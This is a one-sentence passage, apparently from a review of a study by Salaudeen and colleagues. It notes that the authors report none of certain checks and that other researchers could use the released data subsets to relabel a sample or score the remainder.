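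Salaudeen and colleagues report none of these checks, but other researchers could use the released subsets to relabel a sample or score the remainder.
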